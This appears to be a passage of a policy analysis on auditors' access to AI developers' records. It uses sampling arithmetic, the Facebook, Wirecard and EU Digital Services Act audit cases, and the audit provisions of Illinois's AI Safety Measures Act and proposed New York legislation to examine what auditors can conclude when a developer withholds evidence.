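An auditor below AAL-3 works largely from samples, so its conclusions depend on the list it samples from. Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions in a year, counting updates and internal releases, and ten of them violated its framework. The auditor has time to examine 30, which it picks at random.

If N is the number of records, K the number of breaches and n the size of the sample, the chance of finding at least one breach is

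1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no breach. With N = 200, K = 10 and n = 30, the auditor has about an 81% chance of finding a breach.

If the developer leaves eight of the ten breaches off the list, the auditor still draws 30 records, but from the remaining 192, only two of which are breaches. Its chance of drawing at least one breach falls to about 29%, and it cannot tell from the sample that records are missing.

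A larger sample is a poor remedy. The auditor would have to examine 108 of the 192 records to restore its chance of finding at least one breach to 81%. Even if it read all 192, it would find two breaches instead of ten and put the failure rate at about 1% instead of 5%. If the developer had omitted all ten, no sample from the list could contain one. A right to see the complete list and check it against records from another source can therefore be more useful than a right to open more of the listed files.

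Even with a complete list of decisions, an auditor that samples 30 of the year's 200 and finds no breach can be 95% confident only that there were no more than 17 breaches that year. This is not enough evidence to report that the developer "complied with its framework".

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments show the risk of testing a company against its own description of its controls. In July 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued an order to settle charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years, and the company hired the accounting firm PwC to do this.

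According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, PwC's first report, in 2013, was favourable but noted that Facebook had given it little evidence of checking the information device makers provided to be certified to use Facebook's data. Facebook responded by changing the assessment standard.

In emails that the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained, FTC staff also complained that PwC's 2015 report did not demonstrate whether or how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on privacy. In a letter released in 2018, Facebook told the FTC that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined its privacy programme. It added that PwC had received documentation of the controls, including those for acquired companies whose products Facebook had integrated into its own.

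PwC's next report, covering the two years to 11 February 2017, again concluded that the controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion" (quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*). By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the personal data of 87 million users, according to EPIC. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015.

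PwC's opinion may have been accurate about the 61 controls it covered, since they could have worked as Facebook described them. But an auditor who tests only the controls on management's list will miss a risk for which management has no control. It is unclear how much limited access contributed, because the published accounts do not show whether PwC asked for evidence about Cambridge Analytica and failed to get it, or never asked.

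In July 2019 the FTC announced a settlement that required Facebook to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. That order, the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), provides that none of the assessor's findings may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management. The assessor must identify the evidence it examined and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and hand over all relevant material in its possession or control unless it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege.

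The FTC wrote in its fact sheet on the settlement that the assessor must "look under the hood" and not rely "solely" on what management says. The binding text is stricter because it bars the assessor from relying primarily on management's statements. An assessor that relied mostly on those statements and added one token test would no longer be relying on them solely, but would still violate the binding text.

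The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering the six months to April 2021. It concluded in a 230-page report that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, Protti (2021), described the report as only the first step in a long process and wrote that the settlement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy.

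In May 2023, the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed to stop the company, by then called Meta, from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that Meta's privacy programme complied (FTC, 2023). Meta said the agency's preliminary findings were inaccurate or incomplete and challenged the agency's power to reopen the order. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) upheld that power while Meta's court challenge was still pending.

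One would expect a more critical first report from an assessor that could no longer rely on management's word. But the case cannot show how much of the difference was due to access, because other things changed at the same time. Under the FTC's new order, Facebook needed the consent of an independent committee of its board to appoint or remove the assessor, and the assessor had to meet that committee every quarter without management present. Facebook also had a new assessor.

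### KPMG's investigation of Wirecard

The accounting firm KPMG's investigation of Wirecard, a German payments company, is a clearer case of missing access. In 2019 the Financial Times reported, from internal documents, that three obscure companies processing payments on Wirecard's behalf had generated about half of its worldwide revenue and almost all of its reported profit. That October, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate.

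KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (27 April 2020) could not establish whether Wirecard's partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. KPMG had not obtained the transaction data, the partners' contracts with merchants, or bank statements and confirmations for the trust accounts. It had the partners' own statements of what they owed, screenshots from their systems and minutes of meetings with them. But these documents covered only the dealings between Wirecard and its partners, so KPMG could not trace payments along the whole chain to the customers.

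Wirecard caused some of the gaps. According to KPMG, the company supplied some documents months late and others not at all, and repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff. Almost all the documents it supplied were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. Wirecard's management board gave KPMG a representation letter about the trust accounts, dated 4 March 2020, but by the end of the investigation it had not delivered the final representation letter that KPMG had requested.

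KPMG also had to select from an incomplete list, as in the sampling example. Wirecard told KPMG that its management board kept no minutes and provided an overview of the board's resolutions, from which KPMG chose which to read. Wirecard later produced a resolution that was missing from the overview, after which KPMG could no longer judge whether the overview was complete.

Wirecard's partners held other evidence. Wirecard had no database of its own for the 2016 and 2017 transactions, and KPMG said its result was inconclusive largely because the partners were unwilling to take part fully and openly. KPMG's contract was with Wirecard and gave it no claim against the partners.

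Late in the investigation, Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million records for a single month, December 2019. KPMG's interim analysis found no material difference between these records and the accounts. But the records came from the company under investigation, and KPMG had not finished checking how Wirecard had extracted them. KPMG declined to draw any conclusion from them about earlier years.

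Wirecard nonetheless presented the missing evidence as good news. On 28 April, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence for the allegations of balance sheet forgery. This was misleading because KPMG had not found sufficient evidence that the revenues were real either. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published on 3 May, went further, describing the revenues as verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". According to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*, the company blamed the pandemic for late documents and pointed out that third parties controlled most of the missing data.

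In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency. Readers of its April announcement about KPMG's work needed to know whether KPMG could have found incriminating evidence if there was any. Similarly, an AI developer's announcement that its auditor found no breaches means little if the auditor never saw the incident log.

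### Independence and skill

More access does not by itself make a better audit, and PwC's later work for Facebook supports this. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC's assessment of 2017 to February 2019 faulted Facebook's handling of privacy incidents and its vetting of new products. PwC could not complete the assessment but said it would have found the privacy controls insufficiently effective.

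PwC submitted that assessment to Facebook in June 2019, before the new order existed, so the stronger access clause cannot explain the change. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had become public in the meantime, the FTC had reopened its investigation, and Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive. PwC may have looked harder because others were watching. Facebook's controls may also have worsened, or the company may have become more forthcoming under pressure.

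Wanting to keep a client can make an auditor lenient, however much access it has. Homewood and colleagues point out that an auditor's concern for its reputation counteracts this, because companies tend to seek out highly reputable auditors.

What an audit can establish also depends on the auditor's skill. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms high for experience with compliance reviews but low for AI expertise, and specialist evaluators such as METR high for AI expertise but low for compliance experience. An accountant with every training log might not realise that the developer ran its safety test on the wrong version of a model. An AI researcher might notice that but not ask whether the list of releases was complete. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of firm, though shared responsibility can make it unclear who must answer for a mistake.

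The sampling example gives a rough idea of how skill and access interact. The 81% figure assumes that the auditor recognises every breach it reads. If it recognises only half of them, its chance of finding at least one falls to about 54%. If it recognises every breach but the developer leaves eight of the ten off the list, the chance is only 29%, so hiding the records lowers the chance more than halving the auditor's skill. With both problems, it drops to about 15%. These results depend on the numbers chosen, but no amount of skill would help if the developer hid all ten breaches.

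KPMG had a similar experience with Wirecard. Its forensic team was experienced, and it was independent enough to disappoint the company that was paying it, but it still could not determine whether the revenues existed. Its independence did lead it to report honestly what it had failed to obtain, whereas a more compliant firm might have accepted the partners' statements as proof.

Deep access can also threaten an auditor's independence, because someone who spends years inside one company may come to sympathise with its staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore want stricter independence rules at the higher levels. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one source. At AAL-3 the developer is no longer allowed to pay the auditor,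 and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

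## What happens when a developer refuses or delays access?

An auditor that is refused access can ask for less or for something different, escalate the request from management to the board, use the contract's dispute procedure, sue, withdraw, or finish the work and report what it could not see. A long delay leaves it with the same choices, because a document that arrives after the report is published is no use to the report's readers. Since a developer can delay without saying no, the auditor should tell the developer the date after which it will treat an unanswered request as a refusal.

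### Asking again

Auditors of company accounts follow *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, which covers audit reports that depart from a clean opinion. If managers impose a restriction that is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must first ask them to lift it. If they refuse, the auditor must then tell the board and work out whether it can get the evidence another way.

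A narrower request may remove the developer's reason for refusing. If the developer fears a leak of product plans, the auditor can accept documents with the product names blacked out. If the developer objects to the workload, the auditor can accept a sample, provided the auditor picks it. The auditor can also look for another source. If the auditor cannot get the minutes of a safety meeting, it could check calendar entries and interview attendees, though it would then have only their recollection of what they decided.

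Financial auditors do not always have to report that they were unable to carry out a procedure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, addresses this in *AI 23*, an interpretation of its rules. If an auditor cannot watch a stock count, for example because of bad timing, but other procedures satisfy it, there is no significant scope limitation (a restriction that prevents an auditor from obtaining evidence it needs), and the report need not mention the omission. An AI auditor has some reason to mention a refusal anyway, because a regulator may want to know that a developer would not show its safety minutes, even if the auditor managed without them.

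A developer can also limit an auditor's access by negotiating a narrower audit. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor that agrees to report only on a company's balance sheet faces no scope limitation, as long as the company gives it full access to the information behind that balance sheet. An AI developer could similarly exclude its internal models before anyone signs the contract and receive a clean report on the rest. Once the audit has begun, an auditor that follows ISA 210 cannot accept the same change without reasonable justification, so a developer that expects trouble does better to narrow the contract beforehand than to refuse access later.

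Taking a refusal to the board works best if the directors did not know about it. They may worry more about a critical report than a manager protecting a team's files would. The auditor can bring a draft to the meeting, since under ISA 705 it must tell the board why it expects to modify its opinion and give the proposed wording. This gives the board a last chance to supply the missing information. Going to the board will achieve little if the chief executive made the decision to refuse and controls the board.

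If the board backs the refusal, the dispute goes next to the mediator, arbitrator or expert named in the contract. Brundage and colleagues want both mediation and fair arbitration for disputes over access. A binding decision is useful even if the developer defies it, because it settles whether the contract covered the requested document. If it did, the auditor can report that the developer withheld something it had agreed to provide, rather than only that the two sides disagreed. Arbitration is often confidential, so the contract has to let the auditor publish the outcome.

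### Suing the developer

The auditor can sue for breach of contract, but the usual remedy in English and American law is damages, and the auditor's loss is likely to be small. Even damages equal to the whole fee would hardly matter to a leading developer. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more. The parties could agree on a fixed sum for each day of delay, so that the auditor would not have to prove its loss. But courts may refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the interest it protects, so the parties cannot simply choose a figure high enough to deter refusal.

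A court can also order the developer to hand over the documents, but generally only if money would be an inadequate remedy. The auditor has a good argument that money can't replace the missing evidence. However, a final order requires a full hearing, which would probably take place long after the report is due.

Judges can grant interim orders within days, but these are meant to keep the situation unchanged until the full hearing. Disclosure cannot be undone if the developer later wins, so a judge may be more willing to order the developer to preserve the documents than to disclose them. A preservation order is useful if staff might delete the files, but it does not give the auditor any information for the report.

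A customer that hired the auditor has more leverage, because it can refuse to buy the model. If the developer hired the auditor, the most useful financial term may be one that requires the developer to pay the full fee even if its refusal of access forces the auditor to withdraw or to report that it can reach no conclusion. Without that term, the auditor could lose income by being honest about what it could not examine.

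### Which opinion the missing evidence allows

If the evidence is still missing when the report is due, what the auditor can responsibly write depends, under ISA 705, on whether the possible effects of the gap are material and whether they are pervasive. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. It is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, its effects spread beyond specific items, or are confined to a few items but could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts. An error in the explanatory disclosures is also pervasive if it concerns something fundamental to readers' understanding.

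| What the auditor has | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of an error | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not sound |
| Missing evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of what is missing | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion |

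If managers caused a gap in the audit evidence and its effects could be pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where this is practicable and legal. Otherwise, the auditor must disclaim an opinion.

ISA 705 applies to financial statements. An accountant checking a frontier AI framework would normally work under ISAE 3000, which offers the same choice between a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer and withdrawal. If a framework contained forty commitments and the auditor could not see the record of one quarterly threat review, a qualified conclusion would probably be enough. If the developer withheld the approval records for every release, the auditor could say very little about the framework as a whole and would have to disclaim a conclusion.

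The number of missing documents is not a reliable basis for deciding whether to issue a disclaimer. The PCAOB notes that materiality involves qualitative judgements as well as size. One missing test report could justify a disclaimer if it concerned the developer's most dangerous model, because that model might account for most of the risk that the audit report's readers care about.

Under ISA 705, missing records can lead an auditor to disclaim an opinion whether a fire destroyed them or a manager withheld them. The PCAOB is stricter about obstruction, and says the auditor should ordinarily disclaim if the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. It also allows a qualified opinion or a disclaimer if evidence about an uncertain matter once existed but the company's retention policy has made it unavailable. An auditor of an AI developer could treat automatically deleted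 chat messages the same way.

Both standards reject the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion as too weak. The PCAOB also forbids auditors to write that the accounts are sound "except for" the limitation on their work, because the exception must concern the limitation's possible effects on the accounts. In an AI audit, "except for any breaches that the three missing test reports might have revealed" tells readers why the missing reports matter, whereas "except that we did not see three test reports" sounds like a clerical matter.

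Under ISA 705, an auditor that disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts may not give a clean opinion on individual parts of them. It must still describe any other problems it knows about that would have affected its opinion, so the company cannot keep an earlier finding out of the report by cutting off access late in the audit.

ISA 705's preference for withdrawal suits AI audits less well than financial audits, because an auditor bound by a confidentiality clause might leave without any public notice, and the developer could hire another. A published disclaimer would give readers more information. ISA 705 also allows an auditor that has nearly finished to complete what it can, disclaim an opinion, explain the restriction and then withdraw.

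### Does a refusal count as evidence of a breach?

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In court, an adverse inference is a conclusion that the evidence a party withheld would have hurt its case. Brundage and colleagues say their proposal is consistent with established practice and cite the auditing standards ISA 705 and AS 3105.

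ISA 705 and the PCAOB's standard do not support inferring non-compliance from a refusal of access. Under ISA 705, an auditor may give an adverse opinion only after obtaining sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. Without that evidence, it can at most disclaim an opinion or withdraw. The PCAOB likewise prescribes a disclaimer for serious obstruction. ISA 705 adds that restrictions by management may affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud, so a refusal can justify suspicion and more testing elsewhere, but not a finding of non-compliance. If Brundage and colleagues mean only that an unjustified refusal should make the report less favourable, the standards they cite support that claim.

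A refusal can still be evidence of a breach. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have breached a rule. Twelve of those 20 refuse to show the relevant records, and so do 8 of the 80 compliant developers. A refusal would then raise the probability of a breach from 20% to 60%. If 24 compliant developers refused, perhaps because they guard their trade secrets closely, the probability would rise only to 33%. An auditor that reported every refusal as a breach would be wrong 40% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

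The argument for an adverse inference is that the developer holds the evidence and should not gain by hiding it. A framework or contract can serve the same aim by requiring the developer to keep a written review of each model and produce it on request. Failing to produce one is then a breach, which the auditor can report as a fact without guessing what the review would have shown.

### Missing evidence in Digital Services Act audits

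The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year and publish the report. For each obligation, the auditor must give a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative, or explain why it could not reach one.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the nineteen reports from the first round of DSA audits, in 2024. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok disclaimed an opinion on how the platforms assessed and reduced systemic risks, such as harm to public health, but did not give obstruction as the reason. The European Commission was investigating the platforms, and an association of accounting firms had advised its members to avoid conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects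 that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised "illegitimate audit gaps" in the same round.

The firms' justification is weak. Auditors rarely see everything a regulator knows, and an open investigation does not prevent them from testing the platform's own systems and records.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, gave opinions despite an investigation. It reached negative conclusions on parts of X's risk assessment and mitigation. X had told FTI it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it. FTI also found gaps in the analysis X did provide, so its negative conclusions did not rest on the missing document alone. FTI reached no conclusion on X's duty to preserve the documents supporting its risk assessments, because it could not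 verify that X had kept or even created them.

The 2025 round of Digital Services Act audits is the latest with full counts. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 audits, and KPMG is itself an auditor in this market. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat received a positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the number of investigations. Only 6% of opinions on individual obligations were negative. Auditors could not reach a conclusion in about 18% of cases on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

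Zalando, an online fashion retailer, was the main exception to the pattern of investigations. Its auditors cited insufficient evidence for an unusually large share of obligations. They also never found its internal controls strong enough to support an opinion, so they had to test at least some of the results directly. Evidence can be insufficient without a refusal, because a company may never have kept the records an auditor needs.

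X's second audit shows how a missing conclusion can be mislabeled. X had replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, whose *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) lists 75 requirements. BDO's conclusions on 51 were positive or positive with comments. For another 14, nothing happened during the period that would let BDO test the controls in operation, so it assessed only their design. It did not test the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them.

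BDO called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" but wrote that it lacked the evidence to form a conclusion, which is the wording auditors use for a disclaimer. Under the EU rule it quoted, an overall opinion is negative if at least one requirement has a negative conclusion, and BDO had reported no negative conclusions. BDO said its opinion would have been positive with comments if not for the ten untested requirements. At least one of the 19 negative opinions in KPMG's count therefore reflects missing evidence rather than a finding that the platform broke the rules.

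Platforms had not published all of their 2026 Digital Services Act risk reports by 1 December. In Scott and Jahangir (2026), *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, the clearest conflict between a platform and its auditor is about a policy decision rather than access to information. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push users towards less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI, knew what Pornhub had decided and why, so it could reject that reasoning and rate Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

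### A refusal two weeks before the deadline

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to review the risks of each new model before using it internally. The developer introduced six such models during the year. An auditor has checked the public releases and has ten working days left to report on the whole framework. The developer now refuses to hand over the six reviews, saying they describe unreleased products.

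The illustrative clause given earlier allows the developer to withhold material because of a legal prohibition, legal privilege or a specific security risk, but not because of commercial secrecy. The auditor should offer to read the reviews on a company laptop with the product names removed, and on the same day write to the board and refer the dispute to the expert. It would run out of time if it waited for each step to fail before trying the next.

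If the developer accepts the offer on the third day, the auditor has a week to read six documents and can report as if the developer had never refused. But if the documents show that staff used two models that no one had yet reviewed, the auditor has evidence of a breach, and its opinion will be qualified or adverse depending on how serious and widespread the effects are.

If the developer still refuses, the expert has five working days to decide. Even if the auditor wins, it will have only a few days with the reviews before its report is due. If the auditor had first asked for them on the same day, and the developer had taken its own five working days to answer, the decision could have come after the report's deadline. The clause would work better if it extended that deadline by the length of any dispute.

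The expert may decide that the developer was right to refuse, perhaps because one review describes a security flaw that staff have not yet fixed. The developer has then not breached the contract, but the auditor still lacks the evidence and must consider the same range of opinions. The auditor should report that the expert found the refusal justified, so that readers do not assume it was improper.

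If the expert orders disclosure and the developer defies the order, a court is unlikely to settle the matter before the deadline, so the auditor has to establish what it can from other sources. Computer logs might show when staff began using each model, and meeting records might show that a review happened beforehand. This could be enough if the framework only requires a review to happen. If each review must also consider whether the model could sabotage the company's code, the auditor needs to know what the reviewers wrote.

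The logs could also show that staff began using a model a month before its review meeting. The auditor would then have found a breach without reading the review, and should report it whatever happens to the other five.

Suppose the logs reveal nothing of the kind and the developer eventually supplies five of the six reviews. If the sixth concerns a minor update, a qualified opinion is appropriate. If all six are missing and the models are the most capable the company has, undetected breaches could undermine any conclusion about the framework as a whole. The auditor should then disclaim an opinion, in words such as these:

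> The Developer engaged us to examine whether it complied with its Frontier AI Framework. It refused to give us its risk reviews for six models that its staff used during the year. The expert appointed under our contract decided that the Developer had to provide them. We could not obtain the evidence elsewhere, and the missing reviews could have revealed serious breaches. We therefore express no opinion on whether the Developer complied with the Framework.

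The auditor could withdraw instead, but withdrawing with the work almost complete would deprive readers of this explanation. If the contract forbids publishing the explanation, the auditor may have to choose between withdrawing quietly and committing its own breach of contract.

### Does a disclaimer deter refusal?

The developer in this example knows what its reviews contain. If the reviews are in order, withholding them means getting a disclaimer instead of a clean opinion. If they would reveal serious breaches, the developer gains by withholding them whenever a disclaimer would do less damage than an adverse opinion. A disclaimer is therefore a weaker deterrent for the developers with the most to hide.

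When an auditor disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts, the damage can be nearly as great as from a bad result, because lenders and stock exchanges commonly insist on an audit opinion and a disclaimer does not provide one. A developer that volunteered for an audit has less to fear from a disclaimer, unless its customers, insurers or regulators also insist on a clean result. It may even present the absence of findings as good news, as Wirecard did.

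The Digital Services Act audits give little reason to think bad publicity would be more effective. According to Albert, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertainty of the rules. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the association that had advised against giving opinions on matters under investigation. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but it based the fine on its own findings about separate transparency duties. That year, 19 of 23 services received negative overall opinions, so a negative opinion would not have made a platform stand out.

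X's change of auditor was lawful, and a developer could also change auditors after a disclaimer. Brundage and colleagues want standard engagement terms that would stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. One such term could let the departing auditor tell its successor and the public which documents it never received. Customers can also discourage refusals through their own contracts. If a bank's contract lets it cancel its purchase of a model after a disclaimer caused by a refusal, as it could after an adverse opinion, the developer gains much less by withholding the reviews.

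## What do laws and public commitments require AI developers to open to auditors?

Developers can decline to repeat a voluntary audit, but from January 2028 Illinois will require the largest ones to undergo an outside audit every year. It is the first US state to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The Act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. If a company first meets both tests later, its duty begins 90 days after it meets them.

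### What an Illinois auditor may see

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Section 10 also requires a report with each new model and regular summaries of risks from internal use, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, so it falls outside the audit. The auditor may still need the incident log, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as covering the whole Act, which is broader than the Act's text.

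The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. If the developer has redacted the threshold at which it considers a model too dangerous to release, the auditor can read it without showing that it needs to.

For other documents, the auditor must show how the request relates to its own obligations, which are broad. Its report must explain any material deviation from section 10 and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor would therefore have good grounds to ask for approval records, meeting minutes and internal messages.

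The word "materials" is less helpful if the auditor wants to interview staff or inspect computer systems, since the Act mentions neither. The Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors working to those standards routinely question staff, but that requirement applies to the auditor and does not oblige an engineer to answer. It is also unclear whether an unreleased model counts as "materials". Lending a model to an auditor would not, however, oblige the developer to publish a report on it, because under the Act giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it.

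The Act also does not specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary". The engagement contract can fill these gaps, as the earlier illustrative clause does.

### Could security rules defeat the right?

A developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect national security, public safety, or its own trade secrets, confidential business information or cybersecurity. The Act's examples are confidentiality requirements, review on the developer's premises, and restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials.

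The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May entitled the auditor to unredacted materials "as necessary" and did not mention security protocols. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, added them. It also strengthened the audit by extending access to all reasonably necessary materials, requiring the auditor to be competent, and barring financial ties between auditor and developer. According to Capitol News Illinois, lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

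Redactions under the Act must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, but the Act sets no such test for security protocols. Read literally, it would let a developer require the auditor to read 2,000 pages in a supervised room without taking notes.

A court would have reasons to reject that reading. The protocols concern how the auditor handles materials, and a rule that made the audit impossible would contradict the duty to grant access. Auditing standards also require records. The IAASB's ISAE 3000, for example, requires auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced outsider to understand what they did and found. The Act also exempts auditors' "work papers" and "notes" from public-records requests if those documents reach state officials, which suggests legislators expected auditors to take notes.

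Still, an auditor that has to argue this in court has probably already missed its deadline. Suppose it wants to match 5,000 entries in an access log against a list of 300 authorised staff. It cannot do this reliably without taking notes, but it doesn't need to take anything away if it may work on a company computer and leave its notes there.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to write their security protocols into auditors' contracts well before 2028. Auditors have as much reason to negotiate early. Latham expects few firms to meet the Illinois act's requirements for both expertise and independence. This should improve those firms' bargaining position, though a developer can still choose whichever qualified firm accepts the tightest restrictions.

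### Penalties for refusing access

The Act lists the failures for which a large developer can face a civil penalty, and refusing access to an auditor is not one of them. The closest listed failure is not having a third party perform an audit "as required by" the subsection that contains the access right. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access does not meet that description. This argument would be persuasive if the developer had withheld every release approval and the auditor had disclaimed an opinion, but much weaker if one set of minutes were missing from an otherwise complete audit.

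The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers. The Act also sets a specific penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration statement.

A developer that lies to its auditor may be easier to penalise than one that refuses to answer. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, whether or not they are public. Such a statement to an auditor could therefore break the law unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The ban is weaker than the criminal offence in British company law.

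Only the attorney general can enforce these penalties. The Act itself gives the auditor no right to sue, but it preserves remedies under other law, so the auditor can still sue for breach of contract. The Act also bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's results, which should stop a developer from withholding the fee because the auditor disclaimed an opinion.

The attorney general also has to learn of the refusal. The auditor's report must describe the "nature of the information reviewed", so the auditor can use it to record what it did not receive. But the confidentiality terms that the Act permits could discourage the auditor from speaking to officials directly. The Act's whistleblower provisions protect only certain employees, and only for what they tell state and federal authorities and some people inside the company. They do not protect auditors or cover what employees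 tell an auditor. The contract should therefore state that the auditor may report a refusal to the attorney general and that the developer's staff may speak freely to the auditor.

### Which version of the report officials receive

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency.

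Law firms give conflicting accounts of whether Illinois officials will receive a full or redacted copy of the audit report. Shumaker, in *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, tells clients that officials will receive "full reports". Cooley contrasts the redacted public version with "the audit report" that officials get. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), mentions a copy on request and does not discuss redaction. Latham, Wilson Sonsini, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, all describe a redacted copy. DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), adds that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted one.

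The enacted text supports DLA Piper's reading. Officials can request access to the report, but only "with redactions", which developers can make on the same grounds as in published documents. The 11 May amendment would have let developers redact the officials' copy only where federal law required it, but the 19 May amendment removed that limit.

One provision exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the report that officials hold. It does not oblige the developer to give them one, although it seems to imply such a duty. Legislators evidently thought officials might come to hold an unredacted version, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit.

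A redaction has to be "necessary", and the attorney general could argue more narrowly that this depends on who will read the document. A developer may need to hide a testing method from its competitors but not from an official who can keep it confidential. The developer would reply that legislators considered giving officials a fuller copy and changed their minds.

Developers make the first decision about what to redact from reports on their own conduct. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. They must keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. The next year's auditor could check the redactions, because section 10 includes the rules on them, but by then an improperly hidden finding might be a year old.

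### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties on the same kind of developer, but neither requires an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, an earlier version of the RAISE Act required an audit, but that requirement was removed before the bill reached the governor in 2025.

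Both states do require a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham calls this a self-described policy commitment, and a developer can keep it vague. A precise commitment would have more force, because the attorney general in California, New York and Illinois can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to give an outside auditor every pre-release test result within five days, withholding one would be a violation. Such a promise would also close the gap in the Illinois penalties, but only for developers willing to make it.

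The New York State Senate bill *S. 10373* (2026) would add an annual audit to the RAISE Act. The auditor, which the bill calls a third-party verifier, would check whether the developer had followed its framework and identify where the framework was too unclear to assess. It would also check whether the developer had properly redacted its published documents, and whether the developer's statements to the public and to officials conflicted with the audit's findings.

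The developer would have to give auditors access to everything it had submitted to the state office that administers the RAISE Act, unredacted versions of its published documents, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. These requirements are worded much like Illinois's. But by July 2028 the state office would also have to set the level of access developers must provide for a "meaningful assessment", and it would have to review its rules every year.

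The office could, for example, require grey-box access to every model the framework covers, and no developer could negotiate a lower level of access. It could also raise this minimum as testing methods improved. But developers might lobby for a low minimum, and auditors might then struggle to get more access than it required. The first audits could also take place before the office had written any rules, because the bill would take effect soon after becoming law.

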